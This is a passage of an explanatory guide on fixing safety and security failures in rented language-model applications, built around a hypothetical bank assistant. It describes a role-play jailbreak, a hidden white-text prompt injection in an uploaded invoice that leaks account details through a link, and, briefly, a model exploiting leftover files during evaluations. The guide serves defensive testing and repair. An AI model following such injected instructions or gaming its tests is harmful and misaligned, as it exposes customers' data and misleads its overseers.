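# Fixing safety and security failures in deployed language-model applications: prompts, guardrails and the limits of fine-tuning

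## Which parts of a language-model application a company can change

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what should follow the text it has received. A company that wants a chatbot or a document assistant usually rents a model from a provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which trains the model and sells access to it. The customer company's product team builds and runs the application. The application sends text to the provider's computers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program make requests of another, and receives text back.

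How much a company can change depends on how much of the application it owns. The *AI Security Scoping Matrix* from Amazon Web Services sorts companies into five scopes. In Scope 1, employees use a public chatbot, and in Scope 2, the company buys office software with AI features already built in. In Scope 3, the company builds its own application and calls another firm's model through an API. In Scope 4, it also trains that model further on the company's own data, and in Scope 5, it trains a model from scratch. Product teams are commonly in Scope 3. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 agents (systems in which a model works through a task in several steps) and found that 17 ran on closed models and 14 involved no tuning of the model's weights.

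A hypothetical bank in Scope 3 has a phone app with an assistant that answers questions about accounts, explains charges and reads documents that customers upload. The assistant runs on a base model, meaning the model as the provider supplies it, before any training by the bank. A customer uploads a builder's invoice and asks, "Do I have enough to pay this on Friday?"

### One request, from the customer's message to the screen

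The bank's application sends the model more than the customer's question. It starts with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation, which here describe the assistant's job, its tone and the subjects it must avoid. (Microsoft's documentation uses the word "metaprompt".) The model does not know the bank's current rules unless somebody supplies them, so the application searches the bank's documents, finds the page on payment cut-off times and adds the relevant passage. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The application also adds the text of the invoice. All the text the model receives is called the prompt, and the customer's one line may be the smallest part of it.

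An input guardrail checks this text first. A guardrail classifier is a separate model that scores inputs or outputs for some quality, such as abuse or signs of an attack, and can block, change or flag those whose score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate, the share of bad items that the classifier catches, but also tends to raise the false positive rate, the share of acceptable items that it flags.

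When the model runs, its first output is a tool call because the prompt doesn't contain the customer's balance. A tool call is a structured request that names a function (say, "get balance") and fills in the details. The bank's programmers have given the model a description of each available function and the inputs it takes. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model never runs anything on its own. The bank's code looks up the balance and sends the result back in a new request, together with the conversation so far. The model may respond with another call, perhaps for the payments due before Friday. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer or stops for some other reason, such as a length limit. Throughout, the model receives only the functions' descriptions and results, while the bank keeps the code behind them.

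The answer passes through an output guardrail, a classifier of the same kind applied to the model's text, and then the app displays it. The app's code determines whether a web address in the answer becomes a link the customer can tap, whether images load, and whether a standard warning appears underneath.

### Who controls each step

| Step | What the bank's product team controls | What the provider controls |
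|---|---|---|
| User message | Who can log in, what they can upload | Usage policies for its service |
| System prompt | All of the wording | Rules that rank above it |
| Retrieved documents | Which documents the search covers, and for whom | Nothing, if the bank runs the search |
| Input guardrail | Any classifier the bank adds, and its threshold | Built-in filters and the settings it exposes |
| Model | Which model to call | Parameters and training |
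| Tool calls | The bank's own functions, and which provider tools to switch on | The running of its own tools |
| Output guardrail | Any classifier the bank adds, and its threshold | Built-in filters and the settings it exposes |
| Display | Everything | Nothing |

If the bank used an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and train within the terms of its licence, the bank would control most of the items in the right-hand column. With a rented model, the two parties share control of several items in the table.

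Control over guardrails can be split between a company and its model provider. Microsoft's guidance on shared responsibility for AI divides an application into a platform layer (the model and the machines it runs on), an application layer and a usage layer, and generally assigns responsibility for security to whoever performs the task in question. Microsoft builds a safety system into its Azure OpenAI Service that filters the model's inputs and outputs. It also tells customers that an application needs its own safety system to inspect the content that goes into the prompt and the traffic with plugins and data sources. A company could therefore have two filters checking the same text and fully control only its own, though the provider may let it adjust some settings on the other.

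A company's control over tools also varies. The bank's code runs the balance lookup, so the bank can add any check before it. However, Anthropic offers versions of web search and code execution that run on its own servers, where a single request may trigger several searches before a response comes back. The product team can turn on such a tool and read the results, but its own code cannot check each search before it runs.

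The bank can word the system prompt however it likes, but the prompt has limited authority over the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's published rules for how its models should behave, which centre on a ranking of instructions. Hard rules, mostly prohibitions on things like help with physical harm, override anything that a developer (here, the bank's product team) or a user writes. Below them are defaults, such as tone and level of detail, which developers and users can change. The bank can therefore make its assistant formal or forbid it to discuss investments, but nothing the bank writes is supposed to lift a hard rule.

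The bank controls retrieval, which can expose confidential records. A database can restrict each user to certain records, but according to AWS, models "have no concept of access control" over data inside them or in the prompt. If the bank's search pulls another customer's letter into the prompt, the model cannot reliably treat it as off limits, so AWS advises companies to apply permissions before the data reaches the model. The risk is common, as 69% of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed retrieve confidential data.

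### Three findings at the bank

Suppose that the bank's testers spend a week with the assistant and come back with three findings.

In Finding A, the assistant gives personal investment advice. A customer with £20,000 in savings asks what to do with it, and the assistant recommends a particular fund and an amount to invest. The bank has no permission to give such advice, and the system prompt already includes this restriction. The customer's question was an ordinary one, not an attack. The bank does want the assistant to explain what an index fund is. Declining that question too would be over-refusal, which means declining a request that the application should have served.

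In Finding B, the assistant writes abusive text. It declines a direct request for insults about a named neighbour, but writes them when the tester presents the request as dialogue for a play and pushes for a few more turns. This is a jailbreak, a user's attempt to make a model break its rules.

In Finding C, an uploaded builder's invoice contains a paragraph in white letters on a white background, which the customer can't see. The paragraph instructs the assistant to look up the account and end its reply with a link. The assistant does so, and the link's address contains the customer's account number and balance. When the customer taps the link, those details go to a server that the invoice's author controls. This technique is called prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads, such as an email or a web page. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it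 may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a close parallel in which a job applicant's CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate.

Specialised advice, harmful content and data exfiltration (the transfer of data to somewhere it should not go) are all familiar problems. Lakera's *Remediation Guidance*, a security vendor's guide to fixing problems found by its automated scans, has entries for all three.

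Findings A and B are safety failures because the output itself is harmful, false or forbidden, and showing it to the user is enough to do the damage. Finding C is a security failure, in which an attacker obtains data or causes an action. This kind of failure happens only when several steps in the request path go wrong together. The hidden paragraph would have achieved little if the assistant could not have fetched account details, or if the app had not turned the address into a working link.

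The industry does not draw this line consistently. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software risks, ranks both kinds together. SC Media reported that OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications has prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second, and misinformation further down. OWASP also uses "prompt injection" more broadly. Its definition, as given in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, includes a user's own messages and so covers many jailbreaks.

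Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, show the same disagreement. Google's AI scheme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and what it regards as content problems, but according to SecurityWeek it covers attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive information. OpenAI has separate safety and security bounties, and puts hijacked agents and data exfiltration under safety. It excludes jailbreaks from the safety bounty and sends reports of access beyond a user's authorised permissions to the security one, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. Which team handles Finding C could therefore depend on the company.

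Microsoft's rule is more practical for someone planning a repair. Microsoft grades the manipulation of a model's responses by the resulting security impact and assesses content problems separately. The same manipulative prompt might produce an offensive poem in one application and reveal a stranger's bank balance in another, depending mostly on what the application around the model can access.

### Why there is no line of code to correct

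If the bank's app displayed the wrong balance, a programmer could correct the statement that calculates it and expect the same input to give the right figure. Finding A can't be traced to a statement like this, because the model's behaviour comes from its parameters, typically billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no identifiable handful of them holds a rule about investment advice.

At each step the model uses those numbers to calculate a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or part of one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a complete reply is the product of these steps:

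P(reply | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × p(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

where t₁ is the first token of the reply, t₂ the second, and so on. Every factor depends on the whole prompt, so a change of wording anywhere in it can shift the outcome. And because applications commonly let the software pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, the same question can produce a correct refusal at ten o'clock and a fund recommendation at five past. If the recommendation appears in one run out of fifty, ten test runs will miss it about 82% of the time (0.98 multiplied by itself ten times). Testers for this reason report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the unwanted behaviour, where an ordinary software test would report a pass or a fail.

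Variation compounds when a model plans a series of actions. Teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave this as one reason for limiting how many steps an agent takes. In the accompanying survey, 68% of deployed agents run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

David C gives a further cause of Finding C by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into web forms. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text in a separate slot that the database never runs as a command. David C argues that language models offer no equivalent, because inside the model there is no distinction between instructions and data, "only ever 'next token'". The system prompt and the white text on the invoice arrive as parts of one sequence. Training can make a model tend to favour the system prompt, but cannot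 guarantee that it will. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a full remedy, and that a model is best thought of as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. The bank's assistant could be misused in this way because it can read an account that the invoice's author cannot.

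Even the provider, which can change the model's parameters, cannot directly edit a single behaviour. OpenAI gives several reasons why its released models depart from its published rules. Training can lag behind a revision of the rules or accidentally teach something that contradicts them, and it cannot cover every situation that arises in use. A model can also give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently when the situation changes.

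### Five places to make a repair

The bank's options follow from the table of who controls what.

1. It can revise the system prompt, for instance by spelling out what the assistant should do when a customer asks where to invest.
2. It can configure guardrail classifiers to catch investment advice, abuse or suspected injections on the way into the model or on the way out.
3. It can restrict the application around the model, which means limiting the data the assistant can fetch, the functions it can call and the content the app will display.
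4. It can fine-tune the model, changing its parameters through further training on examples or rewards that the bank chooses; this moves the bank into Scope 4, where, according to AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization*, the customer controls the training data and the customised model while the provider keeps control of the original.
5. It can seek a fix from the provider, by reporting the failure or by switching to a better model when one is available.

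## Testing whether a fix works

Whichever of these repairs the bank chooses, it needs evidence that the repair works. One good answer is weak evidence because the same prompt can produce different replies. Before changing anything, testers save the failure with its full context, rerun it many times and find the part of the application that let it through. They also write variants of the case and set some aside. Then they change one thing and run everything again. If the repair works, they add the case to a regression set, a stored collection of past failures and ordinary requests that the team reruns after every change.

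### Saving the failure and locating it

Reproducing Finding A takes more than a screenshot of the assistant recommending a fund, because the customer's question was only a small part of the prompt. *How should teams turn LLM red team findings into lasting controls?*, a guide from the security website NHIMG, recommends recording the model version, system prompt, retrieval path and tool permissions, along with the expected safe behaviour, a scoring rule and an owner. The bank also needs the original invoice file for Finding C, because a printout would lose the white text.

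Even a complete record of a failure may be impossible to rerun once the provider removes the model version. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page schedules the August 2025 version of GPT-5 for removal on 11 December 2026, after which most customers will be unable to repeat a failure on it. Repeat runs are worth collecting while the version is still available.

Each run should start from a clean state, with a new conversation and a reset test account. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes internal tests in which its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading files left over from earlier attempts. Leftover state can also make several runs fail for the same reason, so those runs provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs.

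The testers trace the saved request to locate the fault. In Finding C, they check whether the hidden paragraph reached the prompt, what score the input guardrail gave it, which account details the model requested and whether the app turned the address into a link. They could then remove the hidden paragraph and rerun the same prompt to confirm that the paragraph caused the behaviour.

Successes need the same scrutiny, because a refusal can come from a guardrail or from the model itself. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two separately, which is easy when the guardrail replaces the model's reply with a fixed message. The guardrail's share of refusals ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on what content it received. In one comparison, two protected systems looked similarly safe, refusing 100 and 91 of 100 harmful requests. The first system's guardrail produced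 99 of its refusals, while the second's produced none. A bank using the second system would be paying for a classifier that contributed nothing on those requests, and might find out only when it switched to a model that refused less.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the bank reruns Finding A 100 times after a repair and sees no fund recommendations. The true failure rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well, the testers look for the rate *p* at which 100 clean runs in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

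(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

After 100 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. For *n* clean runs, it is roughly 3 divided by *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A rate just under 3% would still mean nearly 300 bad answers in every 10,000 similar questions. Medical trials have the same problem with complications that no patient has yet suffered. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning that zero observed events do not show zero risk.

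The same calculation applies to repeated attacks. If an attack works 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

| Number of runs or tries | Upper bound on the failure rate if all are clean | Chance that a 2% attack succeeds at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 18% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 64% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 87% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | over 99.9% |

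The row for 299 runs matches a figure in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which gives 299 as the number of runs needed for less than a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a system that fails 1% of the time.

A clean result is also stronger evidence of a fix when the failure was more common before the repair. If the assistant recommended a fund in 20% of runs, 100 clean runs afterwards are very strong evidence of a change. If it did so in 2%, an unrepaired assistant would still pass 100 runs about 13% of the time, and the bank would need 149 clean runs to get that chance below 5%. Testers who don't measure the failure rate before the repair can't tell which case applies.

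A claim of "0% attack success" means little without the number of attempts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that an unexplained 0% may be a small nonzero rate rounded down.

These figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble the requests the assistant will get in use. Repeating one question a hundred times shows only how the assistant handles that wording, and customers will use others.

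### Harmful rewordings and harmless neighbours

A fix can be too narrow or too broad, so the bank needs two sets of test requests, one for each problem. The first contains variations of the harmful request, which the assistant should now decline, such as the question about £20,000 with a spelling mistake, the same question in French, or a similar one about a pension pot. The second contains harmless requests that resemble the harmful one, which the assistant should still answer. For example, "What is an index fund?" uses similar vocabulary, and "I have £20,000 in savings, how much of it can I transfer today?" is phrased similarly.

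*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this pair of tests. The researchers started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections, cut them by hand to 15,314 and gave these to eight open-weight models. An automated filter reduced the 122,512 replies to 6,380 apparent failures. The researchers ranked these by harmfulness, reviewed the top 200 for each model and kept 50 per model, or 400 verified failures in total. Each is a harmful answer that a particular model actually gave, so a fix has something to repair.

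For every failure, a language model then writes 29 neighbouring prompts. Nineteen keep the harmful intent but change the wording, language, punctuation, letter case or spelling. The other ten are harmless. Five of these copy the structure of the original, and five reuse its alarming words in an innocent context. The Harmful Neighbour Correction Score is the percentage of the original and its 19 harmful variants that the tested model refuses. The Benign Neighbour Preservation Score is the percentage of the ten harmless prompts that it does not refuse.

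Canesse and colleagues used the scores to compare four ways of editing a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while processing a prompt. The edits shift those numbers in a direction associated with refusal, without changing the model's parameters. The simplest method, AST, applies the same shift to every prompt. CAST applies it only when the activations look like those for a harmful request, while AdaSteer and AlphaSteer adjust the shift for each prompt. The table averages the results over four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

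| Edit | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.4% |
| AST | 90.2% | 51.5% |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% |

AST had the best results on harmful prompts, but it also made the models refuse almost half of the harmless neighbouring prompts. With AST, Google's Gemma 4B refused all but 28.4% of them. A general benchmark can miss this damage. On Llama 8B, CAST lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by only 0.07 percentage points, but the share of harmless neighbouring prompts that the model did not refuse fell by 26.3 points.

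The unedited models refused 30.4% of the harmful prompts, even though the test set consisted of confirmed failures and their close rewordings, because some of the rewordings had never produced a harmful response. If a tester tries a few rewordings after a repair and sees refusals, the model may have refused those prompts before the repair too, so the rewordings also need to be tested beforehand.

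The ranking of the edits did not hold on a much larger model, Llama-4-Scout. On that model, AST preserved 94.5% of harmless requests but refused only 62.5% of harmful ones, so a team can't rely on another model's results. A bank that rents its model can't make these edits, since they require access to the model's internals, but it can use the two scores to test a new system prompt or guardrail. It should grade the harmless answers more strictly than PatchBench does, because a reply that isn't a refusal can still be useless to the customer.

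### Holding cases back and changing one thing

If the bank's engineers revise the system prompt until all 30 of their variants pass, they have shown only that the prompt handles those 30. They might have added a sentence about pension pots that does nothing for a question about an inheritance. The testers should therefore withhold some variants, both harmful and harmless, from the engineers until the repair is finished. Similarly, Canesse and colleagues chose the strength of each edit using one group of prompts and reported scores on another. A withheld variant stops being an independent check once the engineers use it to improve the repair, and the testers then need a new one.

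The engineers should also make one change at a time. If they reword the system prompt, lower a guardrail's threshold and switch models at once, they can't tell from a better score which change helped, or whether one made the results worse while the others improved them.

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three separate changes to Claude Code, its programming assistant, affected different users at different times in March and April 2026, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline in quality. One change was a new line in the system prompt that limited the length of replies, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. They withdrew the line four days after its release. Anthropic now runs a broad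 set of tests for every change to that system prompt, and releases changes gradually when they might make the assistant less capable.

### Attackers who try again

Stored attacks don't adapt to the application's responses, and holding some cases back doesn't change that. A real attacker who meets a refusal can try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

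Later studies have found a similar but often smaller gap. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested defences on two small open-weight models with 300 harmful requests. They compared a single attempt from a fixed list with an automated attacker that had up to ten attempts. Their strongest defence combined extra instructions in the prompt with a check on the reply. The automated attacker raised the attack success rate against this defence from 9.7% to 45.0% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 4.0% to 11.7% on Llama-3.1-8B.

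Repeated tries explained most of the rise on Qwen. In a sample of 100 requests, the attacker beat the strongest defence on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it could not. The result also shows the limits of treating tries as independent. If every request had the same 9.7% chance of success on each try, ten tries would have succeeded about 64% of the time. The actual figure was 45%, which suggests that some requests succeed quickly while others keep failing, and an average does not show which requests are in each group.

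Testing against a fixed list of attacks can lead a team to choose the wrong defence. On Llama, a safety reminder placed after the user's message and a technique that marks the message as data performed about equally well on the fixed list, with attack success rates of 8.0% and 7.0% respectively. Against the persistent attacker, the rates rose to 16.3% for the reminder and 31.3% for the marking technique.

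Two studies from June 2026 found similar results for prompt injection. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on one small model, and by 11.5 points on another. In *AutoDojo*, an adaptive attack partly recovered the success rate against most of the defences that had suppressed a fixed attack. It did worse than the fixed attack in a few cases, partly because it had to produce injections unlike the ones it started from.

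These studies don't show whether stronger commercial models would resist such attacks, but *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that they might not. Its attacker made more than 20,000 attempts on nine configurations, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. In separate tests, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all leaked the secrets placed in their prompts. When ordinary program code checked replies before delivery, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.02% on the leak rate, but it assumes independent attempts from an unchanging source. These attacks evolved, and a future attacker may try different ones.

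For Finding B, the bank should give a tester or an automated attacker a fixed number of attempts against the repaired assistant and report that number with the result. This can take little compute. Bayoumi and colleagues needed about four minutes per request on a single consumer graphics card. A team that rents its model should first check what testing its provider allows, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that submitting harmful queries to commercial models frequently led to account suspensions.

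### Errors in the grading

Hundreds of runs produce more replies than people can read, so teams often have another language model grade them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared such judges with human labels on 6,642 replies to attacks. One automated judge had flagged every reply as harmful, but human labelers judged only 1,437 harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Combining their verdicts didn't solve the problem, because on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

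That is a hard test because it left out all the replies that the first judge had passed as safe, including the plain refusals that are easiest to grade. A judge's accuracy also depends on what it is asked to decide. Canesse and colleagues used an automated judge to decide whether a reply was a refusal, and it matched the majority view of three people on 92.6% of 202 samples. Recognizing a refusal is much easier than deciding whether a reply is harmful. Finding A is somewhere between the two in difficulty, because the judge must tell an explanation of index funds from a recommendation to buy one.

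A team can correct for a judge's errors if it measures them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people and the judge label the same sample of replies. This gives the judge's detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*. If *t* is the true failure rate, the judge will report a rate *r*, where

r = d × t + f × (1 − t), and so t = (r − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the judge catches 90% of real investment advice and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers. If it flags 7% of all answers, the best estimate of the true failure rate is (0.07 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 2.4%. Even after a perfect repair, the judge would still flag 5%, and engineers who didn't know this could spend weeks trying to fix failures that don't exist.

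The correction is uncertain because *d* and *f* come from a limited sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises reporting confidence intervals and warns against assuming that a judge makes the same errors on every model's output. A repair may change the style of the assistant's replies, which may change the judge's errors, so people should label a fresh sample after the repair.

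Anthropic recommends grading with ordinary code where possible. For Finding C, a short program can search every link in a reply for the test account's number without judging tone or intent. Where only a model can judge, Anthropic suggests letting it answer "Unknown" and recommends reading transcripts regularly. Its own staff learned the value of this when Claude Opus 4.5's score on a research benchmark rose from 42% to 95% after they corrected faults in the grading and the tasks and loosened restrictions in the test setup.

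### The regression set and where to keep it

Once a repair passes, its case goes into the regression set, along with the similar harmless cases. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and expects a regression set to pass nearly 100% of the time. Some failures are normal because outputs vary. If each of 50 cases has a 1% chance of failing on a single run, the whole set will pass only about 61% of the time, even when nobody has changed anything. The bank could run each case several times, allow a small failure rate for wording, and stop the release if any run leaks an account number.

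Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* gives an example of what a regression set can catch. An insurer's instructions to a coding assistant include a line against logging full responses from the claims system. Someone deletes the line to shorten the file, which seems safe because other checks already keep fields marked as personal data out of the logs. The change automatically triggers the regression set, and one test fails because the assistant has written code that logs a free-text field from a made-up claim. The field contains a customer's name and phone number but isn't marked as personal data. The line is restored before the change takes effect.

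Some product teams kept their tests on OpenAI's Evals platform, which stored test cases, ran them and displayed the results. OpenAI announced on 3 June 2026 that it was closing the platform, made existing tests read-only from 31 October and scheduled the shutdown for 30 November. It scheduled its store of reusable prompts to shut down on the same day, so teams that used both had to move their prompts as well as their tests.

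As a replacement, OpenAI recommends Promptfoo, an open-source tool that keeps tests in a file alongside the application's code. OpenAI (2026) had announced in March that it was acquiring the company behind the tool. In its migration guide, OpenAI (2026) describes rebuilding each test by hand and warns that similarity scores may differ between the two systems. It advises teams to validate any rebuilt grader, especially a model used as a judge, before relying on it to detect regressions.

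When a team switches to a new grader, a drop in the pass rate from 98% to 95% may reflect a change in the grading, not in the application. Teams that saved their old replies and grades can run the new grader on the same replies and check where the grades differ. Other teams will have to label a new sample by hand before they can trust the new scores.

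## Revising the system prompt

Rewriting the system prompt is usually the easiest repair to try. The bank's product team controls all of the wording, can change it without a training run and can undo a bad edit in minutes. Pan and colleagues found that people wrote the prompts by hand, alone or with a language model's help, for 79% of the deployed agents they surveyed. The new wording helps only if the model follows it when a customer's request or the text of a document conflicts with it.

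### Where the system prompt gets its priority

The system prompt reaches the model in the same sequence of tokens as the customer's question and the invoice. The model gives the system prompt priority only because the provider trained it to, and only to the extent that the training worked.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued that the models of the time often gave a developer's instructions no more priority than text from strangers. They proposed ranking system messages above user messages, and user messages above the output of tools such as web search, and built training examples to teach this ranking. When instructions were compatible, they split one request into pieces (a poem, in Spanish, of 20 lines), placed the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions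 conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it could not proceed.

Wallace and colleagues applied this training to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its resistance to attacks rose by up to 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by over 30% even though the new training data contained none. The training also caused some over-refusal, mainly on harmless questions about the model's own instructions and on harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. It worked far better than writing the ranking into the system prompt of a model without the training. A product team therefore can't give its prompt much authority just by stating there that the prompt outranks everything else.

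OpenAI has since added a rank for developers, between its own system message and the user. The bank's standing instructions belong at that rank, though most people would still call them a system prompt. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the policy as a rule about sets of replies. Let Bᵢ₋₁ be the replies that all the higher ranks allow, and Cᵢ the replies that satisfy the instructions at rank *i*. Then

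Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not

If a customer asks for an answer in French, the application can choose only from French replies that the bank allows. The bank doesn't allow fund recommendations, so under the rule the application disregards a request for one, and the range of allowed replies stays the same.

A trained model follows the rule only approximately. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts that a program could grade, while a second model kept rewriting the lower-ranked message to find a version that made GPT-5-Mini break the rule. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. In conflicts between developer and user, the kind that matters most to the bank, it rose from 83% to 95%. The training set also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, where a refusal counted as a failure. Without these, the model's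 helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

### How often current models obey

Until recently, models were poor at putting higher-ranked instructions first. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues in which GPT-4o followed the higher-ranked instruction in 47.0% of conflicts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 20.3%. The conflicts were over things such as format, which a program can check.

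Newer models do much better on average, but they differ widely. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work at the security company HiddenLayer, ran 2,323 conflict scenarios five times each on 32 model configurations. In some scenarios the user asked for something that the system prompt forbade. In others the user made an ordinary request, but a web page, email or file that the model read contained a separate instruction.

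| Model | Kept the system prompt's rule against the user | Resisted instructions in tool results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The bank should test both kinds of conflict, because a team that tested only whether customers could persuade the model to break its rules would have rated Grok 4.20 close to Claude Opus 4.6.

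Results also depended on the rule. Limits on topics and opinions held in 93.8% of conflicts with users, which is encouraging for Finding A. Models were slightly worse at spotting indirect requests (83.1%) than direct demands to break the rule (85.8%). In an indirect request, the user asks for something ordinary that happens to break the rule, as the customer with £20,000 did. In the test closest to Finding C, a support ticket contains an instruction to disclose the details of another ticket. Models resisted it 86.8% of the time on average, so roughly one attempt in eight worked.

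Some models give the system prompt no special weight. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts over formatting, vocabulary and style. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others the position of the instruction made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but the researchers could predict from its internal activations which instruction it would follow. By shifting those activations, they raised the rate at which it followed the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. A bank that rents its model can't do this and can change only the prompt's wording.

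### Five edits to the wording

Suppose that the bank's original prompt read as follows.

> You are a friendly assistant for the bank's customers. Help with any question about their money. Keep answers short. Do not give investment advice.

The second sentence invites the question about £20,000, and the last forbids advice, which the prompt never defines. The model has to infer whether explaining an index fund counts as advice, and whether "any question" takes precedence over the ban.

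The bank can replace "investment advice" with the acts it wants to prevent, such as naming a fund or suggesting an amount. McCauley and colleagues found that a ban on one named tool held in 89.5% of conflicts, while a ban on all tools held in only 53.2%. Because these were different rules, the comparison only suggests that narrower rules hold better. The evidence for firmer wording is stronger, because they compared firmer and weaker versions of the same rules on 99 shared scenarios. A plain statement held 78.3% of the time. Adding clauses that closed off workarounds, along with an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule, raised this to 93.2%. GPT 5.4 rose only from 98.4% to 100%, while Qwen 3 235B rose from 33.1% to 70.6%.

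The bank could explain in the prompt that the rule exists because the bank has no permission to recommend investments to individuals. This might help the model with cases the rule doesn't list, such as a question about an inheritance. McCauley and colleagues did not separately test the effect of giving a reason, so the bank should run the prompt with and without it and keep the reason only if the results improve.

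**Examples.** A few sample questions can show where the line falls, especially if they include harmless questions close to it. Indirect evidence suggests that examples in the input strongly influence a model. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) includes 504 tests that use demonstrations of unrelated tasks to try to distract a model from realistic system prompts. GPT-5-Mini scored 88% when Guo and colleagues ran these tests, so the demonstrations apparently distracted it in some of the rest. The bank should not take its examples from the test cases it has withheld.

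**A refusal script.** When McCauley and colleagues added a script with the exact words of a refusal to the firmer wording, the average score fell from 93.2% to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. To pass, a model had to keep the rule and also produce the script, so many of these failures may be replies that declined in other words. If the bank's lawyers insist on a particular sentence, the app can display it under the answer. Otherwise, the prompt can describe what a refusal should contain and leave the wording to the model.

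**Marking untrusted text as data.** For Finding C, the bank can send the invoice's text in a separate message or between clear delimiters, and state in the system prompt that documents contain information, never instructions. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, models resisted injected instructions 63.4% of the time on average without such a warning, 69.3% with a brief one and 76.2% with a detailed one. The effect varied widely by model. The detailed warning raised the resistance rate of Grok 4.20 from 31.0% to 88.9%, but that of Amazon's Nova 2 Lite only from 31.6% to 35.2%.

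Attackers can fake delimiters, and adding text that imitated a boundary lowered average resistance from 75.4% to 69.6%. Models that resisted usually still did their job. In a check of 10,000 replies that resisted, 79% fully completed the user's task and another 17% mostly completed it.

### More refusals or better judgement

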